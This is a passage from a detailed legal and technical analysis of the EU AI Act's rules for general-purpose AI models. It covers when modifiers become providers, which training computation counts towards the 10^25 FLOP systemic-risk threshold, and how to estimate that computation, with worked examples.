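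The dispute matters most for models that a company never intends to release in the EU. A company planning a European release should notify in advance, even if it keeps the model internal for months first, as OpenAI did for six months with GPT-4. For a model meant to stay in-house, the case for notification is strong when the model supports a product or affects people's rights in the Union. It is weaker when the model only helps to build its successor. That work could be considered essential to a future product, but the Commission's example does not mention it. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

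### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, for example on medical or legal texts. Recital 97 recognises that such changes can produce new models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the recital and Article 3(3) together support treating a company that markets a modified model as a provider. But the Act does not define "AI model", which leaves doubt about whether the rules cover some modified models at all. The paper attributes the uncertainty about who counts as a provider to the same gap.

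The Commission considers a downstream modifier a provider only if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The modifier must also be a separate company that is not acting for the original provider. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear whether the customer or the original provider is making the change, and the Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor.

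Suppose a company further trains a model that was originally trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The company becomes a provider if its own training uses more than a third of that amount, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so using 5 × 10^24 FLOP would not make it one.

Cedar may not know the original figure, because many developers keep it secret. If it cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^23) for any other general-purpose model. Cedar's 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then make it a provider, although the same work would not have done so had it known the original figure. The substitute limit is lower than the real one for any original above 10^25 FLOP, so modifiers have a reason to ask for the number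 or estimate it.

The Commission chose a proportion because the same modification costs more on a larger model. Because training compute rises with parameters as well as data, one dataset takes about ten times as much computation on a model with ten times as many parameters. A fixed limit would therefore treat the same fine-tuning differently depending on the model's size. If both companies train all the parameters in a similar way, the parameter count cancels out:

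modifier's compute ÷ original compute ≈ modifier's training examples ÷ original training examples

Roughly, a modification then meets the criterion if the modifier trained on more than a third as much data as the original developer. Few fine-tuning projects come near that. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

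The original provider faces no such limit. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working document from April 2025, proposed that a developer's own changes could also create a distinct model. For the systemic-risk duties, it would have presumed a distinct model if the changes used more than roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission dropped this idea, and the final Guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A leading developer can therefore add 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to its model without creating a new one, while an outside company that did the same to Cedar's starting model would become the provider of a new model.

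A modifier that becomes a provider has lighter documentation duties than the original developer. Under Recital 109, it only has to document its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the data it added. The Commission sets no comparable limit on the systemic-risk duties in Article 55.

### The presumption for modified models

If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier becomes a provider, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

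Article 51 contains no presumption about modified models, only the one based on training compute. Where the original model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the compute presumption usually gives the same result as a presumption about modified models. If the rules on which computation counts include the original training in the modified model's total, that total is above 10^25 FLOP before the modifier does anything.

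The difference appears when the original model is in the systemic-risk tier despite being trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Birch's hypothetical model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, matches the leading models. If Cedar modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a third of the original compute, Cedar becomes a provider, but the combined total is only 8.5 × 10^24. Article 51(2) therefore does not apply, and the presumption of systemic risk is based only on the non-binding Guidelines, without the delegated act that Article 51(3) requires for new thresholds or indicators.

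The presumption is often a sensible prediction, because a model that starts among the most capable will usually still be among them after more training. But a modifier might narrow a model to a few tasks or train it to forget dangerous knowledge. The Commission can also designate a model because of its reach, such as its number of business users, and a small company's modified version does not inherit those users. If the original was designated for its reach, the Commission would be presuming capabilities that even the original may not have had. A modifier in Cedar's position should still notify, since the Commission intends to enforce its reading, but the modifier could argue in court that the Commission must prove the model's capabilities.

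### Small changes that alter the risk

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists the advantages and drawbacks of a compute limit for modifiers. Computation is relatively easy to measure, and a limit tends to cover the companies with the most resources. But it misses changes that need little computation, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. The exact limit is somewhat arbitrary, and companies can stop just below it or arrange their training to need less computation.

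The one-third rule has all these weaknesses, and its limit is very high when the original model is large. Cedar could spend 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP modifying the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP without meeting the criterion. It would have to notify if it used the same computation to train a general-purpose model from scratch.

The Commission justifies the limit by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification of that size will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, so its risk assessment should consider the possibility that someone will remove the safeguards with little compute. This division of responsibility is workable when the provider keeps the weights on its servers and can refuse a customer. If the provider has published the weights, it can anticipate the removal but cannot stop it.

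Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that a small modification significantly changed the risk and made the modifier a provider. But the Commission's footnote on notification covers only the compute-based triggers, so such a modifier would have no clear duty to notify.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping a compute threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a check on whether the change introduces or increases a risk. One of their examples is a model that gives harmful advice in sensitive conversations because its human-feedback tuning left out psychological warning signs. Consequence scanning could find this problem, which a compute test would miss. It would also give companies less certainty, since they could no longer settle the question with a calculation. Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler compliance for small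 and medium-sized companies, and separate testing in which the original developer tests the base model and the modifier tests its version in the setting where people will use it.

Another option is to measure how far the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, describes two methods. A tester can compare the original and modified models directly, through either their capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Alternatively, a regulator can use proxies that are easier to obtain, such as the fine-tuning method, the amount of computation or the amount of data, if these predict the change in behaviour.

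Comparing the modified model directly with the original could catch changes that require little computation, but the choice of test matters. A model stripped of its safeguards may score the same as before on mathematics and programming, so the comparison would need to include answers to dangerous requests to detect the change. The modifier would also need access to the original model, and testing takes more effort than estimating computation.

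Pacchiardi and colleagues think there is no objective way to choose how much change makes a new model, and they leave the threshold to policy and law. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning could alter a model's behaviour. According to the Joint Research Centre, the expert work behind its studies informed the Guidelines, in which the Commission chose computation from the possible proxies for such change. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend experiments to test how well these proxies predict changes in behaviour. The Commission cites none for its one-third figure, which it bases on an "expectation" that a modification of that size will change the model significantly.

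## Deciding which computation counts towards the total

Article 51(2) sets its threshold for the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, but does not list which computation counts. Under Recital 111, the total includes computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, generating synthetic data (using a model to write training examples) and fine-tuning.

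The European Commission's general rule, set out in an annex to the Guidelines, is that providers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because training methods vary widely and change quickly, so it gives examples of what counts and what doesn't. Providers have to decide for themselves how the rule applies to techniques the annex doesn't mention.

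This broad count applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For models outside the systemic-risk tier, the Commission counts only the computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. One model can therefore have two totals, a smaller one for the 10^23 criterion and a larger one for the presumption.

### Computation that counts

The computation used to update a model's parameters always counts towards the total, at every stage from pre-training to the last round of fine-tuning. This includes running each example through the model (a forward pass), working backwards to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error (a backward pass), and adjusting the parameters.

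The computation used to generate synthetic data counts if the public cannot access the data. This includes the forward passes for examples the provider discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, because the provider could not have selected the 10 without generating the rest. The Commission mentions only the computation used to generate the data, so the provider does not have to add the computation used to train the model that wrote it.

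A company has to count the computation used to generate private synthetic data even if it buys the data or produces it with a competitor's model. In its April 2025 consultation draft, the AI Office acknowledged that such a company might not know how many samples the supplier had rejected, and proposed accepting reasonable, documented estimates. The final annex omits that passage, but the Commission still accepts approximations where precise information is unavailable.

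The total also includes the computation used to train any parameters that a developer reuses. Developers can merge several models by combining their parameters, or start training from an existing model's parameters instead of random ones. Suppose a company takes an openly published model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although the company performed less than a third of that computation.

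Merging models can lead to double counting. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, trains two copies separately with another 2 × 10^24 each, and averages the results. Adding up all the computation behind each copy gives 1.2 × 10^25, but the developer performed only 8 × 10^24 operations. The Commission does not address this case. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre, recommends counting a shared base once. That is the better reading, since Article 51(2) refers to the computation used and the developer trained the base only once.

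### Computation that providers can leave out

The Commission lists six kinds of computation that providers need not count, and gives a reason for three of them. It warns that the list may change as technology evolves.

Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for a developer that collects text from the web and cannot tell which pages a chatbot wrote. The wording also exempts a developer that generated a dataset itself and then published it, which makes less sense because that developer knows how much computation it used.

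Providers can also leave out "purely diagnostic" work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing), because it does not improve the model. The word "purely" limits this exemption. If a provider saves its model's answers from a red-teaming exercise and trains on them, the answers become private synthetic data, and the computation that produced them seems to count under the general rule.

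Some computation improves a model only through what people learn from it. The Commission exempts this too, including exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique and failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards. The second example is close to the rule on rejected samples. If a team tries nine recipes for generating data, abandons them and uses only data from a tenth, the first nine are exempt because the team only learned from them. If the team generates ten batches and a filter picks the best examples from all of them, all ten batches count. A developer that wants to rely on the exemption should record which batches are experiments when it generates them.

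The Commission gives no reason for the other three exemptions. One covers the training of a parent model used in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Another covers the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during training. According to Erben and colleagues, nobody can reliably work out how much of the computation spent on one model adds to another's abilities, which would be a reason for both exemptions.

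The last exemption is for recomputing activations, the intermediate results of a forward pass. The backward pass uses these results, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete and recalculate them. The repeated calculation produces the same numbers and so adds nothing to the model's abilities. It still takes chip time, so a provider that estimates its total from hardware use may want to subtract it.

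### A worked tally

A hypothetical company, Elm, has developed a general-purpose model and recorded all the computation it used.

| Item | FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 2 × 10^23 | No |
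| Training a reward model | 1 × 10^23 | No |

Elm spent 1.38 × 10^25 FLOP altogether, of which (7 + 1.5 + 2) × 10^24 = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP counts. This is above the 10^25 threshold, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The largest item, pre-training, is 30% below the threshold, so a company that checked only its main training run would wrongly conclude that the presumption did not apply.

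Elm's total exceeds the threshold by only 5%, so how any one item is treated decides whether the model crosses it. If Elm published its synthetic dataset, the exemption for public data would reduce the total to 9 × 10^24 without changing the model, but Elm's competitors would also get the data. The Commission does not say whether the data must already be public when the developer trains on it.

### The consultation draft and the Joint Research Centre study

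The Commission reached this rule by widening the AI Office's draft. The draft covered activities carried out as part of training or feeding directly into it, and excluded work done before the large pre-training run, such as prototyping, small test runs and the search for good training settings. The final rule has no such cut-off in time and instead counts computation that itself improved the model. The two versions mostly give the same results, because early experiments usually improve the model only through what people learn from them. The clearest changes are the exemptions for public synthetic data, parent models and auxiliary models, none of which the draft mentioned.

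Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs specifically for this model that depend on the model's current state.

Under this test, most synthetic data does not count, even if it is private, because a developer can store it and use it to train other models. They compare it to a dataset written by people, whose production nobody measures in FLOP. They also argue that synthetic data is hard to count in practice, because the same training example may be the best of 10 attempts or the best of 100, and so has no standard amount of computation. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training computation. But they accept that synthetic data generation should count because Recital 111 names it.

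The Commission's rule is harder to apply, but it follows the recital and stops developers from easily avoiding the threshold. If the computation used to generate private data did not count, a developer could shift computation from training into producing better examples, and its total would fall while its model improved. Under the narrower test, Elm's total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply.

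The two approaches also differ on models built from existing parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some sections of the network process each piece of input, and a developer can use previously trained models as the sections. Under the Commission's rule on reused weights, the provider adds up the computation used to train each of them, so three models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, giving 4 × 10^24, because they think the combination mainly reuses existing abilities. They concede that a developer could then hide computation by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, although they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

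| Computation | Draft, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 | Joint Research Centre study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count if reusable |
| Public synthetic data | No exemption | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if reusable |
| Early research and failed experiments | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
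| Training a parent model for distillation | Not mentioned | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training a reward model | Not mentioned | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, unless the two models train each other |
| Starting from existing models | Add all of them | Add all of them | Count only the largest |

The study also recommends a shortcut that the Commission did not adopt. Providers would not have to track minor operations in detail if together these made up less than 20% of the total. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because the two usual ways of estimating a model's computation differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and averaging the two still leaves an error of nearly 20%. They reason that a smaller item would fall within that error. The shortcut works well for a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but not for one near the threshold. A provider that had tracked 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP could have a true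 total of up to 1.06 × 10^25. The Commission instead allows an error margin on the whole estimate.

### Later development by the same provider

The European Commission treats a provider's later work on a model, including work by its contractors, as part of the same lifecycle, so the model's total can keep growing after its release. Suppose a provider releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then adds 1.5 × 10^24 of training in the spring and 1 × 10^24 in the autumn. The autumn update brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold. For this reason, the Commission expects providers below the threshold to monitor their computation throughout the lifecycle.

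Recital 111's reference to enhancing capabilities "prior to deployment" is a weak reason to exclude training done after release. Under the recital, the total "includes" activities before deployment, which does not rule out later ones, and Article 51(2) has no cut-off date. A provider also trains each updated version before deploying it.

The lifecycle rule also reduces paperwork. The provider keeps one set of documentation up to date and carries out one continuous assessment of systemic risks, instead of starting again with every version. A new large pre-training run starts a new lifecycle and a new count. The AI Office said this explicitly in its draft, and the final text implies it.

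### Distilling a large model into a small one

The lifecycle rule is hard to reconcile with the exemption for parent models when a company distils its own model. Suppose a company called Fir has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It wants a version for phones that needs less computation, so it trains a much smaller model to imitate the large one. Fir uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP running the large model to produce examples, which it keeps private, and 2 × 10^24 FLOP training the small one.

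If the small model is a separate model, its total is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. The exemption excludes the 5 × 10^25 FLOP that Fir used to train the parent, but the computation used to run the parent to produce examples still counts. Fir would have only the basic duties for the small model, and could benefit from the open-source exemptions if it published the weights.

If the small model is a later stage of the large one, it is part of a model with systemic risk, and Fir must assess and mitigate its risks under Article 55. The Commission gives this reading some support. It defines "model" broadly because distillation, quantisation (storing parameters with less precision) and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's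 Legal Edge, similarly concludes for the lower tier that smaller variants made by distillation or quantisation are still general-purpose models if the larger original was one.

A quantised model should clearly share its parent's classification, because quantisation keeps the trained parameters in a more compact form. Distillation, however, usually produces a new network whose parameters the developer trains separately. If every distilled model shared its parent's classification, the exemption for parent models would also have very little effect, except for companies that distil someone else's model.

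The Commission confusingly applies the exemption "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". A sensible reading is that when a model learns from its own earlier outputs, the provider does not count the model's original training a second time. Letting a provider ignore the training of the model it is assessing would contradict the rule that parameter updates always count.

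The two rules can mostly be reconciled by deciding whether to count the parent model's training based on how the provider made the small model. A small model with its own large pre-training run has its own lifecycle, and the exemption keeps the parent's training out of its total. If the provider instead cuts parts out of the parent and retrains the rest, the small model continues the parent's lifecycle. It also reuses the parent's weights, so the parent's training would count in any case.

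Fir's small model falls between these cases, because it starts with new weights but learns only from the parent's outputs. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build a model's general capabilities. Fir's training run could meet that definition, which would make the small model a separate model, but the Commission has not said so. Until it does, the cautious course is for Fir to include the small model in the parent's risk assessment. This should add little work, since Fir must already assess the parent.

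### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use it to teach models to follow instructions and to reason through problems step by step. The AI Office's draft listed one form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, among the activities that count. The final annex does not name reinforcement learning, but its rule on parameter updates clearly covers part of the process.

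It is less clear whether generating the attempts counts, and this can be most of the computation. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the total. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but language models also learn from their own attempts.

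The attempts should count under the general rule, because the model could not improve without them. They also resemble private synthetic data, for which the Commission counts even discarded samples. Erben and colleagues agree that the attempts count, because they depend on the model's current state and lose much of their value for training a different model.

Elm's classification depends on this question. Suppose that only 3 × 10^23 of its 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning was used to update parameters, and the rest to generate attempts. If only the updates counted, Elm's total would fall to 8.8 × 10^24, below the threshold. Elm should not rely on that reading, because it has little support in the annex.

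Two smaller questions remain open. The Commission exempts the training of a reward model but does not mention the computation used to run it when scoring attempts. That computation helps improve the main model, so it probably counts under the general rule. The Commission also exempts the training of value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going, even when the value function and the main model are the same network. But training that network also changes the main model's parameters, and computation that does so always counts. A provider with this design can avoid the conflict by counting the shared updates in full.

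The computation used after pre-training has grown. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training computation. For DeepSeek-R1, they estimate that about 20% of computation was used after pre-training, much of it to improve reasoning. They say they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier. They also say that DeepSeek was the only company making reasoning models that had published detailed information about its training.

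Some of this later training uses very little computation. When the Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu model to prefer better answers, one step used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train the original model. The model's average score across a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Safety training counts for less only if the Commission exempts it. Erben and colleagues advise against an exemption because it is often hard to separate training that makes a model safer from training that makes it more capable.

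### Computation spent answering users

Running a finished model to answer questions, called inference, uses a great deal of computation, especially for models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The AI Office's draft excluded methods that improve a model's abilities at this stage, such as software that helps the model use tools. The final annex contains no such exclusion, and its general rule covers all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, which could seem to include inference.

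Computation used to answer users (inference) probably does not count towards the total. Article 51(2) covers computation used for training, and answering a user does not train the model. Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment. Erben and colleagues also leave inference out, because it happens after the developer has released the model. They accept that extra reasoning time may allow a smaller model to reach advanced abilities, which weakens the link between training computation and capability.

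The difficult case is a provider that saves its model's answers to users and later trains on them. The answers are private text written by a model, so on a literal reading the forward passes that produced them count as computation used to generate synthetic data. This computation could be considerable, since a popular chatbot might generate far more text than any research team would. The provider could reply that it ran the model to serve customers, and that Recital 111 covers only activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities. That argument is reasonable for ordinary conversations, but much weaker if the provider generates several answers to each question and uses the customers' choices to decide which ones to train on.

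## Calculating the total: two methods with worked examples

Once a provider knows which computation counts, it has to estimate the total. The European Commission lets providers use any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. The annex to its Guidelines describes two common methods. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by how long and how fast they ran. The architecture-based approach estimates computation from the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. A provider can use one approach for part of its total and the other for the rest.

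In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2024), Heim and Koessler noted that there was no standard way to measure training compute, which could cause trouble for regulators. They did not think the details were critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth, which hardly matters to a regulator following the leading models, but it can determine whether the presumption applies to a company whose total is near 10^25 FLOP.

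### Counting chip hours

The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs).
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak theoretical speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the average utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips actually reached.

In one of the Commission's examples, an unnamed language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 GPU hours on H100 chips. (One GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, so this figure already combines N and L.) The Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second, and a utilisation of 50%:

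370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23, a small difference in rounding.

Rearranged, the same formula gives the chip time needed to reach 10^25 FLOP. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so reaching the threshold would take about 5.6 million H100-hours. A cluster of 16,000 H100s would get there in about 15 days, and a cluster of 1,000 would take nearly eight months.

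If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. If the cluster has more than one type of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each type. For 12,000 H100s at 989 TFLOP/s and 4,000 A100s at 312 TFLOP/s, the average is about 820 TFLOP/s.

### Counting operations per token

The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of passes a model makes over its training data by the operations in each pass. For large, dense language models built on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, the Commission gives an approximation:

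C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (words and word fragments), counted each time the model processes them. One of the Commission's example models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. "Dense" means that the model uses all its parameters for every token.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four, because the computer has to work out how the error depends on each parameter and also how it depends on the incoming number, which is needed for the previous layer. Updating the parameters adds almost nothing because it happens only once for each large batch of tokens. Some software counts a multiplication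 and its addition as one operation, so a developer using such a count must double it.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. With 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) does the same sum and rounds it to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues put one stage of the model's fine-tuning at 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP and described that as 1% of pre-training, which implies 3.5 × 10^25 for pre-training. The two figures may share the same formula, so their agreement is only a modest check. But even if the estimate were 30% too high, the true total would be about 2.5 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

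### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so P should be the number of these active parameters. Using the total number of parameters would greatly overstate the computation.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, the French company's documentation page for its largest model, listed 1.05 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones on 6 October 2026. These figures give two very different answers to the question of how many training tokens would take such a model to 10^25 FLOP:

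- with active parameters, 10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 34 trillion tokens
- with total parameters, 10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.05 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 trillion tokens

The second answer is too high by a factor of 21, so a company that made this mistake could notify the Commission about a model far below the threshold.

The number of active parameters, P, also depends on whether the embedding and output layers are counted. The later version of the page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), dated 5 November, gives 52 billion. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, a post on a personal blog, explains that the model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, or 52 billion including those two layers. With 52 billion, the model would reach the threshold at about 32 trillion tokens. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, mostly looks up stored values and does little arithmetic, whereas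 the output layer does a full multiplication. The best figure for P is therefore between 49 and 52 billion, and the choice changes the answer by at most 6%.

These parameter counts can't show whether Mistral's model is above the threshold, because that also depends on how many tokens Mistral used and how much other computation counts. For example, Maier reports that Mistral did about three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the October preview and the release of the weights. A formula based on pre-training tokens would miss that work.

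### Long contexts

The formula 6 × P × D leaves out the work a transformer does to compare each token with the earlier tokens in the same sequence. This work grows with the length of the sequence. The Commission addresses it in a footnote, accepting the formula only for dense transformers whose parameter count is far above a twelfth of the input length in tokens.

As worded, that test excludes almost no models. Even for a sequence of a million tokens, one-twelfth of the length is only about 83,000, so any model with a billion parameters passes easily.

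The fraction makes more sense if the footnote is meant to refer to the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. In a standard dense transformer of width d, each layer has about 12d² parameters and so performs about 24d² operations per token in the forward pass. Comparing the token with the earlier ones in a sequence of n tokens, and combining the results, takes about 2 × n × d more operations on average, so the extra work is n/(12d) of the work the formula counts. The backward pass increases both amounts in the same proportion.

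For a model with a width of 16,000, sequences of 8,000 tokens add about 4%, which a provider can usually ignore. Sequences of 128,000 tokens add about 67%, and a million tokens would add more than five times the original amount. Many developers use methods that compare each token with only some of the others, so the real increase may be much smaller.

Training compute depends on the length of the sequences used in training, not on the longest input the finished model accepts. Mistral's model accepts a million tokens but may not have been trained on sequences that long. If a tenth of the training tokens were in 128,000-token sequences, the model in this example would need about 7% more computation, which could push an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the 10^25 threshold.

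### Number precision

Chips work faster on numbers stored at lower precision, meaning with fewer digits. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The European Commission says providers should count all operations equally, regardless of precision, so an 8-bit operation adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one.

6 × P × D counts operations directly, so precision makes no difference to it. In the hardware formula, H must be the peak speed for the format the developer used. The 989 TFLOP/s figure is for 16-bit numbers, so a developer that used it after training in 8-bit format would report about half the true total. If the cluster of 16,000 H100s did all its work in 8-bit format at the same utilisation, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a week instead of 15 days.

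Article 51(2) measures training compute only in floating-point operations, so on a literal reading, integer (whole-number) operations would not count towards the threshold. Heim and Koessler instead define training compute as operations of any kind, because developers might move away from floating-point numbers.

### Wrong utilisation figures

A provider can usually look up the number of chips, the hours and the peak speed, but utilisation is harder to establish. The Commission assumes 50% in both of its hardware examples without citing a measurement. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, assuming for simplicity that it runs at full speed throughout. At 50% utilisation, the total would be about half.

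The Commission's own example shows how uncertain the assumption is. Under the architecture formula, a model with a billion parameters would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to use 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest token count given for any other model in the Commission's list is 36 trillion. If the example model had also trained on 36 trillion tokens, the formula would give 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the Commission's estimate, and the chips would have averaged about 16% of their peak speed. Alternatively, the 370,000 hours may have included work other than ordinary training.

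It is also easy to overstate the total by using the wrong utilisation figure. Monitoring software often reports utilisation as the share of time a chip was busy, which can be 95% even when the chip performs far fewer operations than its peak speed allows. The formula uses the share of peak speed achieved. The table shows the difference this makes for a run of 5 million H100 hours.

| Utilisation entered | Estimated total (FLOP) |
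|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 35% | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 95% | 1.7 × 10^25 |

The total passes 10^25 at a utilisation of about 56%.

A provider can measure utilisation by recording how many tokens its cluster processes each second. Suppose 16,000 H100s are training a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Each token takes 6 × 405 × 10^9, or about 2.4 × 10^12, operations, and the cluster's combined peak is 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second. Utilisation is about 50% if the cluster processes 3.3 million tokens per second, and about 31% if it processes 2 million. But the hardware estimate then depends on the architecture formula, so the provider can no longer use one method to check the other independently.

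The two methods can also give different results because the hardware method includes recomputed activations, which don't count towards the total. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The hardware estimate would then be a third higher than 6 × P × D, and the provider could subtract a quarter of it to correct for this.

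### Combining the two methods

Elm, the hypothetical company whose countable computation came to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, could have calculated that total using a mixture of methods. Suppose its model is dense and has 100 billion parameters. Pre-training on 11.7 trillion tokens would take 6 × 100 × 10^9 × 11.7 × 10^12, or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Elm also used a model of the same size to write private training data. Writing text needs only forward passes, so the multiplier is 2 instead of 6. If the model wrote 7.5 trillion tokens, including those Elm threw away, the computation was 2 × 100 × 10^9 × 7.5 × 10^12 = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Using a multiplier of 6 would triple this figure.

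The only record of Elm's reinforcement learning might be chip time, about 1.12 million H100 hours. At 50% utilisation, this gives 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of Elm's total of 1.05 × 10^25. But much of reinforcement learning is spent generating text one token at a time, and chips doing this often wait for data from memory. If the true utilisation was 20%, the reinforcement learning took only 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Elm's total was 9.3 × 10^24, below the threshold.

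### The 30% margin

The European Commission sets the error margin at 30% "of the reported estimate". If a provider reports 10^25 FLOP, the true total should be between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be difficult to obtain, especially before training ends.

If the true total is within 30% of the estimate, it could be on either side of the threshold when the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP (the threshold divided by 1.3) and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP (the threshold divided by 0.7).

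| Reported estimate | Lowest true total | Highest true total | Could the true total be on either side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 9 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1.05 × 10^25 | 7.35 × 10^24 | 1.37 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.95 × 10^25 | No |

The Commission gives no special rule for this range. It tells providers to compare their estimate with the threshold, notify if the estimate meets it, and otherwise monitor their actual and expected computation closely. It does not tell a provider at 9 × 10^24 to notify because the true total might be higher, or let one at 1.1 × 10^25 skip notification because the total might be lower. The natural reading is that the provider's best single estimate determines whether it must notify.

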